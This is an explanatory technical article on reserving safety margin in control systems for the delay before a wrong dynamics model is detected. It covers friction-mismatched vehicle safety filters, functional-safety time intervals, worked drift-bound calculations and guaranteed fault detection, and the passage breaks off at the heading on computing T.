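# Reserving Safety Margin for the Time Needed to Detect a Wrong Dynamics Model

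## What must stay safe before a wrong model is noticed?

Engineers often prove a controller safe by modeling how the machine moves, setting a bound on the errors they expect in that model, and showing that no motion within the bound leads to an accident. The proof applies only while the model's actual errors stay within the bound. A frozen road or a shifted load can push them outside it, usually without any immediate sign. A test that compares predicted with measured motion may raise an alarm, but it takes time, and until it finishes the controller keeps choosing commands based on the wrong model. Reserving safety margin for detection time means keeping the machine far enough from danger in ordinary operation that it stays safe during this interval too. The problem arises in control theory and fault diagnosis, and in safe reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and reward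 under safety constraints.

### A filter built for dry road

Tyre grip is one example. The friction coefficient μ is the largest force a tyre can pass to the road, as a fraction of the load it carries. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter for a car near the limit of its grip. A safety filter is software between the driver, human or automatic, and the steering and drive. It passes a command on if the car can still stay on the track afterwards, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that keeps this possible.

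The team computed one version of the filter only for μ = 0.92, the value they had identified for their dry test surface. In simulation, they paired it with a deliberately reckless controller that left the track on every run without a filter. When the true μ was 0.92, the filtered car stayed on the track in all 30 runs. When it was 0.6 or 0.4, the car left the track in all 30 runs at each value.

Smaller errors do less damage. Another version of the filter takes μ as a setting. When it was set to 0.92 and the true value was 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of runs; with the correct setting it never did. Errors of up to about 0.10 caused no failures. Tests in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) suggest that a filter can tolerate larger errors. That filter learned from data at a friction of 1.0. It kept the vehicle safe on all 16 obstacle layouts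 at 0.85 and on 15 at 0.70, while the planner without a filter was unsafe on 3 and 7 layouts, respectively. Sixteen layouts is a small sample, and the difference at 0.70 is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

Sahin and colleagues held grip constant through each run, so a wrong setting was wrong from the start. On a real road, grip changes from place to place, and the car detects a change only after reaching it. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates this on a highway, where the car receives a new friction estimate only once it has entered the slippery segment. If an obstacle lies on or beyond that segment, braking may no longer prevent a collision, although it would have on a normal road with enough warning.

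### Basic concepts

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the commands and disturbances still to come, fixes its future motion. For the car of Sahin and colleagues the list has eight entries, among them speed, heading error and distance from the centre line. A *dynamics model* is a rule that gives the next state from the present state x, the command u and a disturbance d:

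x_next = f(x, u, d)

The disturbance stands for whatever the rule leaves out, and the *disturbance bound* is the largest disturbance the designer has allowed for. In the car model, the disturbance includes an unexplained turning acceleration of up to 1 radian per second squared at full scale. The proof covers any disturbance within the bound. *Model mismatch* means a departure from the rule that exceeds the bound, and its *onset* is the moment it begins.

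The *unsafe set* contains the states the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states in which its centre of gravity is on or beyond the track's edge. All other states form the *safe set*, but from some of them the system can no longer avoid the unsafe set. A car one metre from the edge, pointing outward at 20 metres per second, is still on the track but will leave it. Designers therefore also consider which states the system could enter later. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the system could occupy then, under the stated uncertainty. An *invariant set* is one that the system never leaves once inside, provided the model holds. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) gives the standard formal definition, which requires that every motion starting in the set stay inside it for all later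 time under a given control policy. Designers typically prove safety by finding an invariant set that lies wholly within the safe set.

One way to find such a set is to use a *barrier function* of the state, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The controller may choose only commands that keep the function from falling too fast. In the car's filter, the function may fall at a rate of at most three times its current value per second, so the car must approach the edge more and more slowly and may not cross it. The filter uses f to predict how fast the function will fall, so a wrong μ can make that prediction wrong and the filter unsafe.

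Noticing a wrong model requires comparing its predictions with sensor measurements. The difference between the two is the *residual*, and a *detector* is a rule that turns residuals into an alarm. Sensor noise keeps residuals from being exactly zero, so a detector that fired at the first discrepancy would constantly raise *false alarms*, which are alarms raised when the model is correct. Using a higher threshold or checking the readings a second time reduces false alarms but delays true ones.

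After an alarm, a *fallback controller* takes over. *CESAR* (2023) says this controller must bring the system to a state where it can safely come to a full stop, but need not run the system indefinitely. It also has to be safe without the model that the detector has just rejected. This is hard even for emergency braking, the obvious fallback for a car, because road friction limits the braking force and, as *Braking within Barriers* (2025) discusses, wet or frozen patches can give the wheels unequal grip. A braking plan that relies on a friction coefficient of μ = 0.92 can't serve as the fallback once the detector has found that value to be wrong.

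### Why a proof and a detector still leave a gap

A safety guarantee is an if-then statement: if the system starts in the invariant set and every step obeys f with a disturbance inside the bound, then the system never enters the unsafe set. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) note in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that formal verification gives strong guarantees, but only for models. A mismatch between the model and the real system breaks the second condition. The system may well stay safe after that, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

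In one line of safe reinforcement learning, the learner may try only actions that a verified model permits, so its safety during training is still guaranteed only if the model is accurate. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a remedy that starts with detecting, during operation, that the system has departed from the model's assumptions.

The ModelPlex method derives such checks from the verified model. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the check with a model in which a quantity x grows at the rate x² + x. If the sensors read 2 and then 3 at the next sample, some run of the model connects the two readings, so the check passes. If the next reading is below 2, no run connects them, and the check fails. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), a failed check triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping the robot.

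The obvious design uses the normal controller until the detector fires, then switches to the fallback. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) gives this switch as a two-line formula in which the detector's output, 0 or 1, selects the controller. The formula does not specify the state of the system when the output changes from 0 to 1.

Proofs about such switches tend to assume that the fault is detected immediately. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) concerns a controller that plans several steps ahead from an estimate of its own state, which may become inaccurate. Its theorem guarantees that all constraints hold before and after the failure time, provided the estimation error stays within its bound at every step before that time. An alarm at the first step where the error exceeds the bound meets this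 condition, but if the alarm comes three steps later, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

Mitsch and Platzer prove two recovery theorems, one for rejected commands and one for rejected motion. If the monitor rejects a command before it reaches the motors, the fallback replaces it before any physical harm occurs, and the guarantee stands. If the monitor rejects the observed motion, recovery is certain only for a fallback that acts from the start of the violation, which has already passed by the time the motion can be observed. Software engineers can often halt a faulty program and handle the error afterwards, but with physical systems, Mitsch and Platzer write, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". The second theorem also assumes detection at the first sample that contradicts the model, which a detector that must tolerate noise will often miss.

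### The timeline and the time budget

The sequence of events looks like this:

```
onset              alarm         fallback in effect      unsafe set,


if nobody acts
  |------------------|------------------|--------------------|
    detection delay     reaction time         time to spare
```

*Detection delay* runs from onset to alarm. *Reaction time* runs from the alarm until the fallback controller has taken effect, and it includes computation, communication and the lag of brakes or valves. The requirement is

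detection delay + reaction time < shortest time from onset to the unsafe set.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "shortest", because the mismatch may begin in the worst state that normal operation allows, it may take the worst form the system is designed to survive, and ordinary disturbances may push the system in the same direction as the mismatch.

A car example shows how little time there can be to detect the change, and why the inequality needs care. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 80 metres from a stationary obstacle, when the friction coefficient μ falls from 0.92 to 0.4. Braking at the friction limit takes a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is the speed and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. That is 22 metres on the dry road and 51 metres on the slippery one. A filter that still uses the dry-road value permits full speed until 22 metres before the obstacle,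 which the car reaches after 2.9 seconds. But the car must start braking 51 metres before the obstacle to stop in time, and it reaches that point after only 1.45 seconds. If it starts braking only at the filter's limit, it hits the obstacle at about 15 metres per second.

The unsafe set in the inequality has to include every state from which the fallback can no longer prevent the accident. This makes the budget 1.45 seconds, even though at constant speed the collision would come 4 seconds after onset. A 4-second budget would allow a detector and brakes that together need 3 seconds, and the car would crash. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up force, the *detection deadline*, the latest moment for a useful alarm, comes 1.15 seconds after onset. The deadline depends on speed and distance, so a running system would have to recompute it as they change.

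The example even makes detection look easier than it is. A car rolling straight ahead at constant speed uses very little of its grip, so its measured motion matches the dry-road prediction until somebody brakes or steers. The residual may stay near zero for the whole 1.15 seconds. The designer can allow more time by keeping extra distance in normal operation. This extra distance is the *margin*, and its size depends on how far the mismatch can carry the system before the fallback acts.

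### The same budget in functional safety

Functional safety engineers, who work to keep equipment failures from harming people, already write this inequality into their requirements. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2018 vocabulary of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines the *fault tolerant time interval* as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts this definition and adds the condition that the protective mechanism does not act.

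Mauser and Wagner (2024), in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, explain how engineers divide the interval. The *fault detection time interval* covers finding and confirming the fault, and the *fault reaction time interval* covers the move to a safe state. Their sum, the fault handling time interval, must be less than the fault tolerant time interval. If a vehicle cannot simply switch off, the hand-over to a backup must also fit within that limit. In the automated driving system described in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), each safety goal has its own interval, and every step of the switch from the normal channel to the backup must finish within it.

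ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and excludes their nominal performance, so ice under a car whose computers all work correctly does not count as a fault. The budget applies to model mismatch only by analogy, and the standard does not require this use.

Typical time budgets are short. A steer-by-wire study by the Volpe Center for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, puts the intervals for many serious steering malfunctions at "significantly less than one second". The study notes that short-lived anomalies can occur in any electronic system and suggests rechecking abnormal readings, so this protection against false alarms has to fit into the same fraction of a second. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies the same intervals to cyberattacks and reports measurements on a connected vehicle in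 which one reaction step, managing software containers, took up to 1.71 seconds. A step that long would exceed a steering budget of under a second even if detection were instant.

eeNews Europe's *Functional Safety*, an article by engineers, most of whom work for a vendor of timing tools, gives an example of this division for a milder hazard. A powered driver's seat starts to move by itself on the road, and an analysis of the seat's motion gives a fault tolerant time interval of 3 seconds. The article allows at most 2.5 seconds from fault to safe state. The driver's shock takes one second, and finding and pressing the button that stops the seat takes another. The electronics take 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to register the false command. That leaves 0.2 to 0.4 seconds for everything else.

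Chemical plants have an older cousin of the same quantity. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote the standard IEC 61511, which defines *process safety time* as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. For a first estimate they divide a distance by a speed:

process safety time ≈ (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) / rate of change

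They applied it to a distillation column whose pressure is normally 0.6 bar above atmospheric, with a trip at 0.9 bar and a design limit of 5.3 bar. They checked the estimate with a dynamic simulation in which a valve above the column closes. They did the same for a compressor temperature and a liquid level. In all three cases the time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for a human operator to respond to a safety alarm, so an alarm to the control room could not count as protection, however reliable it was.

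| Span of time | Model mismatch | Road vehicles | Process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the problem to alarm or trip | detection delay | fault detection time interval | time to trip |
| Alarm or trip to effective response | reaction time | fault reaction time interval | response time of the safety function |
| Start of the problem to harm, if nobody acts | time to the unsafe set | fault tolerant time interval | process safety time |

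The definition Akintoye and Harrow quote measures time from the failure, but their formula measures it from the alarm. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, explicitly makes the same choice because the time of the initiating event "may be indeterminate". PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) includes both the time to trip and the time then available for the safety function to respond.

Starting the clock at the trip is reasonable when the detector measures the dangerous quantity itself. If the pressure is 0.9 bar, 4.4 bar of margin remain, however the pressure got there. An alarm based on residuals indicates that the model is wrong, but not how close the system has drifted to the unsafe set in the meantime, so the clock has to start at onset. Monitoring distance alone doesn't solve the problem, because the right alarm distance depends on the dynamics. The car's dry-road filter monitors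 distance to the obstacle, but its threshold of 22 metres is wrong because μ is wrong.

Reaction time needs its own allowance. A common rule is that a safety function should respond within half the process safety time. Dearden shows that this leaves room for the response to slow by about 7% a year, compounded over ten years, as valves stick and sensors foul.

The end of the interval is also hard to fix. Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019), in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, observe that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify and partition the interval but gives very little guidance on how. Five years later, Jones and colleagues point out that engineers can record exactly when they inject a fault into a test vehicle, but judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from proximity, relative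 speed, acceleration and road conditions. They take the hazard to begin when the score passes a chosen threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard as its fault tolerant time interval.

This makes the judgement repeatable, though someone must still choose the threshold. Tests are also biased in the unsafe direction, because the shortest time engineers observe can't be shorter than the shortest time possible and may be longer. Control theory, by contrast, defines the unsafe set exactly, and a worst-case calculation can cover runs that nobody tried, but nobody records the onset in operation.

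### Withstand, reserve or hurry

A designer can try to withstand every mismatch from the start, so that safety never depends on an alarm. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) partly does this with a controller that monitors how the vehicle's body responds and adjusts its safety margin to the observed noise. It does not need an accurate running estimate of road grip. Sahin and colleagues tested a modest version, a filter that guards against every μ within 10% of its setting. It slowed the car from 13.07 to 12.66 metres per second on tracks not used in its training. A drop from 0.92 to 0.4 is far larger, and planning only for the lowest grip does not protect against it. When the filter's setting was 0.30 too low, the car left the track in about 90% of runs, roughly as often as when it was 0.30 too high, because commands suited to a slippery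 road have different effects on a grippy one.

Alternatively, the designer can *reserve* margin for the delay. The designer accepts that the controller will act on a wrong model for a while, calculates how far the system can drift in that time, and keeps the system at least that far from the edge of the safe set. This requires an upper limit on the detection delay, and it reduces performance even when the model is correct, through lower speeds or longer gaps.

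The remaining option is to *hurry*, which means shortening the detection delay when danger is near. A car alone on a wide road can use a slow detector with few false alarms. The same car 60 metres from an obstacle needs a lower detection threshold or a brief test of the brakes, and its designer has to accept more false alarms there. A lower threshold helps only if the mismatch shows up in the measurements before the deadline, and when a car is rolling straight ahead on ice, it may not show up until the car brakes.

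## How much margin does a given delay require?

When a quantity drifts at constant speed, the margin it needs is the speed multiplied by the delay. *RISK* (Abbas, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 units and has an alarm at 90. An attacker raises the inflow and restricts the drain, and the level has reached 96 by the time the operator begins the recovery. The inlet valve then takes about 3 seconds to close, while the water keeps rising at about 1.5 units per second, which adds about 4.5 units. The level therefore rises about 10.5 units above the alarm level, where there are only 10 units of space, and the tank overflows even though the alarm sounded and the operator responded correctly.

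Few machines drift at a constant speed. A load tips faster the further it leans, and a controller with a wrong model of its actuators can increase an error instead of reducing it. To find the margin, the designer therefore has to calculate the motion from when the drift begins to when the controller responds.

### Adding up the drift

Suppose the controller acts at regular intervals, and count time in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on from the onset. In a linear system, the state then follows

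x(k+1) = A x(k) + d(k)

The matrix A describes how the system moves under the mismatch while the old controller is still running. The disturbance d(k) may take any value in a set D. Applying the rule twice gives x(2) = A² x(0) + A d(0) + d(1), and applying it N times gives

x(N) = A^N x(0) + A^(N−1) d(0) + … + A d(N−2) + d(N−1)

The first term is the starting state carried forward. The rest are the accumulated disturbances, of which the earliest has had the most time to grow or fade. If the system may start anywhere in a set X₀, its reachable set after N steps is

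R(N) = A^N X₀ ⊕ A^(N−1) D ⊕ … ⊕ A D ⊕ D

where ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the next.

*An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) derives the continuous-time version for a team of underwater vehicles. After a fault, a vehicle runs damaged actuators with feedback gains chosen for healthy ones. If that combination is unstable, the deviation grows exponentially. Setting the state to its largest permitted value in this formula gives an equation for the longest delay before a new control law must take over.

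In the accompanying simulation, two of five vehicles suffer actuator faults at 25 seconds. The team's states grow without limit unless a new control law takes over. When one starts 5 seconds after the faults, the vehicles stray from their leader for a while and then rejoin it. Rejoining the leader doesn't prove that they were safe, since a vehicle can hit something during the few seconds it strays.

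### The tightened safe set

The calculation therefore has to check every step up to the response. Let N be the detection delay plus the reaction time, counted in steps. The *tightened safe set* S_N contains every state in the safe set from which no trajectory under the mismatch reaches the unsafe set at any step from 0 to N. Using S_N instead of the full safe set to choose commands is a form of *constraint tightening*. The margin is the part of the safe set outside S_N.

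N has to include every stage of the response. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that restores a hijacked controller from a backup. In the worst case, the attacker issues commands for two sampling periods and the restoration takes two more, so the machine must tolerate four.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, use the same kind of set for drones that run untrusted flight software. They write R(φ, t) for the set of states in φ from which the drone stays in φ for a time t, whatever commands the software issues. A supervisor checks the drone once every Δ and hands control to a certified controller unless the drone is sure to stay safe for 2Δ. The first Δ covers the wait until the next check, and the second covers the wait until the certified controller first runs.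 In one example module, Δ is 150 milliseconds, so the supervisor looks 300 milliseconds ahead. A larger Δ makes the system more conservative. The definition also works when the dynamics, rather than the commands, are uncertain.

We can also picture the tightening as inflating the obstacles. For a controller that knows its own state only to within some error, *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) takes the lowest value of the safety function over all states consistent with the estimate, which amounts to inflating each obstacle by the error. To account for drift in the same way, the designer inflates the obstacle at each step k by the disturbances accumulated so far and requires the undisturbed motion A^k x to miss it.

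During the reaction time, the system may not respond to new commands. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) covers machines whose commands take effect only after a fixed lag. The commands that act during the lag have already been sent, so the safety filter cannot affect the system until the lag ends, and starting inside the safe set does not guarantee safety.

The fallback must also be able to work from the state at the end of the N steps. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) describes a computer that reboots to remove a possible intruder. Before choosing the reboot time, it checks that no command available to the intruder can bring the plant to an inadmissible state before the reboot is complete. It also checks that the safety controller can then avoid all unsafe states and reach a recoverable state within a set time. *Output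 Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) similarly requires that the whole tube around the predicted path be safe and that its end lie in the backup controller's set.

### A failed actuator, step by step

Take a machine with a single deviation e from its set point, which must never exceed 10 in either direction. In normal operation the controller halves the deviation at every step, while disturbances add or subtract up to 0.5. Then an actuator fails, and the deviation begins to grow by 10% per step:

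e(k+1) = 1.1 e(k) + d, with |d| ≤ 0.5

In the worst case, every disturbance pushes away from the set point. The accumulated disturbances then form a geometric series:

0.5 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1^(N−1)) = 5 × (1.1^N − 1)

The deviation after N steps is therefore at most 1.1^N |e(0)| + 5 (1.1^N − 1). This worst case increases at every step, so only the last step needs checking. Requiring it to be no more than 10 and solving for the start gives

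|e(0)| ≤ 15 / 1.1^N − 5

| Delay N (steps) | Drift from a start at zero | Largest safe start | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8.64 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 4.31 | 5.69 |
| 10 | 7.97 | 0.78 | 9.22 |
| 11 | 9.27 | 0.26 | 9.74 |
| 12 | 10.69 | none | more than 10 |

With a delay of 12 steps, even a machine exactly at its set point can exceed the limit before the fallback acts. The longest tolerable delay is 11 steps, however carefully the controller behaves beforehand. For a growth factor a, a disturbance bound D and a limit E, it is the largest whole number N that satisfies

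N ≤ ln(1 + (a − 1) E / D) / ln a

which here means N ≤ ln 3 / ln 1.1 = 11.5. Because of the logarithm, extra room buys little time. Doubling the limit to 20 raises the longest delay only from 11 steps to 16, and halving the disturbance does the same. Raising the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.2 cuts it to 8.

Each additional step of delay adds less to the required margin than the one before. In the last column of the table, the first step adds 1.36 units and the eleventh adds 0.53. The drift from a *fixed* start accelerates, but a designer who allows for a longer delay also moves the start closer to the set point, where 10% growth is a smaller amount. However, each step removes a larger share of the remaining range of safe starts, and going from 10 steps to 11 removes two thirds of it.

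The required margin changes if the designer keeps the start fixed and moves the limit, for example by routing a vehicle further from a wall. If the vehicle is on its planned path at onset, the path must lie at least 5 (1.1^N − 1) from the wall for a delay of N steps. Doubling the delay from 5 steps to 10 therefore more than doubles the required margin, from 3.05 to 7.97.

The table also assumes that the fallback can recover the machine from a deviation of 10. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes the safe set from the smaller *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can bring the system back. When deviations grow by a factor ρ per step, a fallback can hold the system at the limit only if it can push the deviation back by at least (ρ − 1) times the limit per step.

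In the example, holding the deviation at 10 takes a push of 1 per step to cancel its growth and another 0.5 to counter the disturbance. If the fallback can push by only 1.2, it can't hold any deviation above 7, because 0.1 × 7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Replacing 10 with 7 in the calculation lowers the largest safe start for a 5-step delay from 4.31 to 2.45, and the longest tolerable delay from 11 steps to 9.

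### When the drift levels off

In a stable system, the effects of old disturbances fade. If the failed machine's dynamics shrank the deviation by 10% per step instead of increasing it, the accumulated disturbance would be 5 (1 − 0.9^N), which never exceeds 5. A path 5 units from the wall would then be safe for any delay. *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* reports the same pattern when the new control law relies on a wrong estimate of where an actuator is stuck. The wrong estimate acts as a constant disturbance, and because the loop is stable, the tracking error settles at a constant value.

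| Change in deviation per step | Drift after 5 steps | After 10 | After 20 | Longest delay with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shrinks by 10% | 2.05 | 3.26 | 4.39 | none needed |
| stays the same | 2.50 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20 steps |
| grows by 10% | 3.05 | 7.97 | 28.64 | 11 steps |

Stability does not guarantee this result, because the drift may settle at an unsafe level. If disturbances can reach 1.2 instead of 0.5, the shrinking system can settle at 12, beyond the limit of 10. Starting from zero, it is guaranteed to stay within the limit for only 17 steps.

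A stable system can also swing widely before it settles. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues therefore argue that designers should measure the largest deviation over a finite period instead of checking only whether the system is stable. For example, suppose two linked deviations each shrink by 10% per step, while the second also adds twice its value to the first. If the first starts at 0 and the second at 1, the first climbs to 7.75 after nine steps before falling. A designer who considered only the 10% shrinkage would expect no deviation larger than the initial 1.

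Drift can also accelerate without any instability. In many machines a command sets the acceleration, so its effect on position grows with the square of time. For this case, Al Maruf and colleagues integrate the worst acceleration once to bound the speed and again to bound the distance. A wrong command that accelerates a stationary vehicle towards a wall at 2 metres per second squared uses up 9 metres in 3 seconds and 36 metres in 6.

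### Nonlinear dynamics

Nonlinear systems have no matrix A to raise to a power, but a similar bound holds. Let x(t) be the path that the assumed model predicts and y(t) the real path, both under the same control policy. Two constants describe how quickly they can separate. The *Lipschitz constant* L limits how much the modeled velocity f can differ between two nearby states:

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ L |y − x|

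The constant D limits the difference between the real and the modeled velocity at the same state. The gap e(t) = |y(t) − x(t)| can then widen at a rate of at most L e + D. Multiplying this inequality by exp(−Lt) and integrating gives

e(t) ≤ e(0) exp(Lt) + D (exp(Lt) − 1) / L

This is a form of Grönwall's inequality. As in the linear formula, the first term carries the initial gap forward and the second accumulates the mismatch. If the two paths start together, only the second remains. For short times it is close to D t, the speed-times-delay rule of the water tank, and later it grows exponentially. A predicted path that stays a distance m from the unsafe set is safe for a time of at least

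t = (1/L) ln(1 + L m / D)

With L = 2 per second and D = 0.5 metres per second, a margin of 1 metre covers 0.80 seconds and a margin of 2 metres covers 1.10 seconds. The function f must include the control policy, because the controller reacts to the state it measures. A policy whose commands change sharply with small changes in the state can make L large and so shorten the guaranteed time.

The bound is safe but can be very loose, because L is the same whether forces pull two paths together or drive them apart. For example, if a system returns to zero at a rate equal to its distance from zero, then L = 1. After 3 seconds the true gap is at most 0.95 D, but the bound allows 19.1 D. A *one-sided* Lipschitz constant avoids this because it measures only how fast two paths separate. It is −1 for this system, and using it in place of L gives the exact maximum gap.

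### What the designer must assume about the mismatch

All these formulas need a set D or a matrix A that describes the mismatch. A mismatch by definition exceeds the model's error bound, so the designer needs a second, wider bound. The tighter bound covers normal operation, and the detector tests whether it still holds. The wider bound covers every mismatch the system has to survive, and the designer uses it to calculate the margin.

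The wider bound can be a list of possible faults, such as one for each actuator that may fail. The designer computes a tightened set for each fault and keeps only the states that belong to every set. This suits machines with a few well-understood parts, but it does not protect against unlisted faults. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) uses a continuous range instead. It assumes that the matrices describing the system after a fault are fixed but unknown and lie within a known, bounded set. This covers partial failures that a list would miss, though the range must still have limits. *Fault detection via output-based barrier functions* (Ballotta, Peruffo and colleagues, 2025) notes that its sets of states that stay safe for p steps after a fault are empty if faults can be arbitrarily severe.

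If the wider bound is wrong, the margin can run out before the alarm. Suppose the designer in the failed-actuator example has planned for a 10-step delay and kept the deviation below 0.78. If the disturbances after the failure reach 1.0 instead of 0.5, the deviation can exceed 10 at the seventh step, three steps before the fallback takes effect.

Some proofs assume that the system stays safe during the delay. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) concerns robot arms whose controller estimates disturbances as it runs. The proof tightens the joint limits in proportion to the estimation error that remains once the estimate has converged, but it assumes that no joint leaves its limits before then. A drift calculation could replace that assumption with a margin.

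### Margin lost to loose calculation

The reachable set can be computed exactly only in special cases (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026, *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*), so engineers usually enclose it in a larger set. This is a safe approximation, because if the enclosure doesn't overlap the unsafe set, neither does anything inside it. But the extra size makes the designer rule out states that are in fact safe.

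A simple rule from Al Maruf and colleagues shows how large the loss can be. They use a barrier function h and find the fastest rate at which any command can make it fall anywhere in the safe set. The reserve c must be at least that rate multiplied by the time η during which the commands may be bad. For the failed actuator, with h = 10 − |e|, h falls fastest at the limit, where the deviation grows by 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 = 1.5 per step. A 5-step delay then needs a margin of 7.5 instead of 5.69, and the longest tolerable delay appears to be 6 steps instead of 11. The margin is larger because the rule uses the machine's worst speed for the whole delay, although the machine reaches that speed only at the end.

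Enclosing the reachable set in a simple shape at every step also wastes margin. If a system only rotates its state, by 45 degrees per step, the reachable set never grows. But if the software encloses the set in an upright square after each step, the square becomes √2 times wider each time, and after ten steps it is 32 times as wide as the original. Computing all the steps from the original set and enclosing only the final result avoids this growth.

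Lützow and colleagues reduce the waste by fitting the model's uncertainty to test data, looking for small reachable sets that still contain every measured output. When the hardware changes, they enlarge the uncertainty or fit it again to new measurements. But a model mismatch comes without warning, so any enlargement has to be in place before it happens.

### Staying inside the tightened set

The guarantee holds only if the system is inside S_N at onset. Because the onset time is unknown, the system has to stay inside S_N throughout normal operation. The normal controller must therefore make S_N invariant under the assumed model. From every state in the set, it needs a command that keeps the system in the set for any disturbance within the normal bound. Without such a command, an ordinary gust could push the system out of S_N just before an actuator fails.

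If S_N is not invariant, the designer has to find a smaller invariant set inside it, and one may not exist. In the example, the healthy controller halves the deviation at each step while disturbances of up to 0.5 act on it. Persistent disturbances in one direction can push the deviation arbitrarily close to 1.0, since 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.0, so no smaller range around the set point is invariant. The controller therefore can't keep the deviation within 0.78, the range for a 10-step delay. It can keep the deviation within 1.36, the range for 9 steps, so the longest delay the machine can tolerate is 9 steps instead of 11. With the weaker fallback, which can't hold deviations above 7, the longest tolerable delay is 7 steps.

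A controller that responded more strongly could recover some of those steps by keeping the deviation closer to zero. Even if it removed the entire deviation at each step, disturbances would still cause a deviation of up to 0.5. With the stronger fallback, that would allow a 10-step delay, whose range is 0.78, but not an 11-step delay, whose range is only 0.26.

If mismatches can recur, the system must also get back inside the set before the next one begins. Al Maruf and colleagues make this a separate condition. Once the controller has recovered, it must raise the barrier function back to the reserved level c within a time τ, and the next attack must begin no sooner than η + τ after the last. If an attack began earlier, the system would have only part of its margin restored.

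## When can the detection delay be bounded with certainty?

The calculations so far have assumed a known detection delay. To obtain it, a designer needs an upper limit on how long a mismatch can go unnoticed under the worst noise and disturbances. Some detectors provide this limit if the noise and disturbances have known bounds. In other cases no such limit exists, but the system can't drift far before the detector reacts.

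### Model invalidation

One type of detector checks whether the model can explain the commands and measurements of the last few steps. It searches for a starting state, disturbances and sensor errors, all within their assumed bounds, from which the model would have produced exactly these data. If no such combination exists, the data have *invalidated* the model, and the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise, the model may still be right. Harirchi and Ozay (2017) use this search as a fault detector in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. It raises no false alarms while the system obeys the model, because the actual starting state, disturbances and sensor errors are then always a valid combination.

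Suppose a tank's level should stay constant, and its sensor can be off by up to 0.1. Readings of 4.95 and 5.05 fit the model, since a constant level of 5.00 explains both. If the next reading is 5.18, no constant level lies within 0.1 of both 4.95 and 5.18, so the alarm sounds.

More common detectors compare a residual with a threshold. Harirchi and Ozay point out that engineers usually analyze only the long-run behavior of these detectors, an analysis that doesn't guarantee an alarm within a finite time. Statistical tests, which measure how unlikely the data are under the model, bound the delay only on average or with some probability.

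### T-detectability

An alarm that is never false may still come late. Suppose the tank starts to lose 0.05 units per step. If the sensor reads too low at first and too high later, the readings may not change at all. But these errors can hide a drop of at most 0.2. Six consecutive readings span five steps, in which the level drops by 0.25, so they cannot all fit a constant level.

Harirchi and Ozay call such a fault *T-detectable*, here with T = 6. Let B_T(healthy) contain every record of T commands and measurements that the healthy model can produce, and B_T(faulty) every such record from the faulty one. The fault is T-detectable if the two sets have nothing in common:

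B_T(healthy) ∩ B_T(faulty) = ∅

In *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models*, Harirchi, Yong and Ozay (2017) call the same property of any two models *T-distinguishability*.

This property bounds the delay. If the fault begins at sample i and persists, the T samples from i to i + T − 1 all come from the faulty system. No healthy motion matches them, so the alarm sounds at sample i + T − 1 at the latest. The detector needs to keep only the last T samples. If the later samples in this window already rule out the model, healthy samples at its start can't change that, because any motion that matched the whole window would also match the later samples. Without a known T, the detector would have to search an ever-growing record or risk missing the fault.

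The proof requires a persistent fault, because a leak that stops after three steps may leave no contradiction in the data. The proof also requires a fault model that excludes very small faults. Any leak of at least 0.05 per step shows within six readings, but no T is long enough to reveal every leak, however slow. An unmodeled fault can still set off the alarm, but the proof doesn't bound the delay.

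### Computing T

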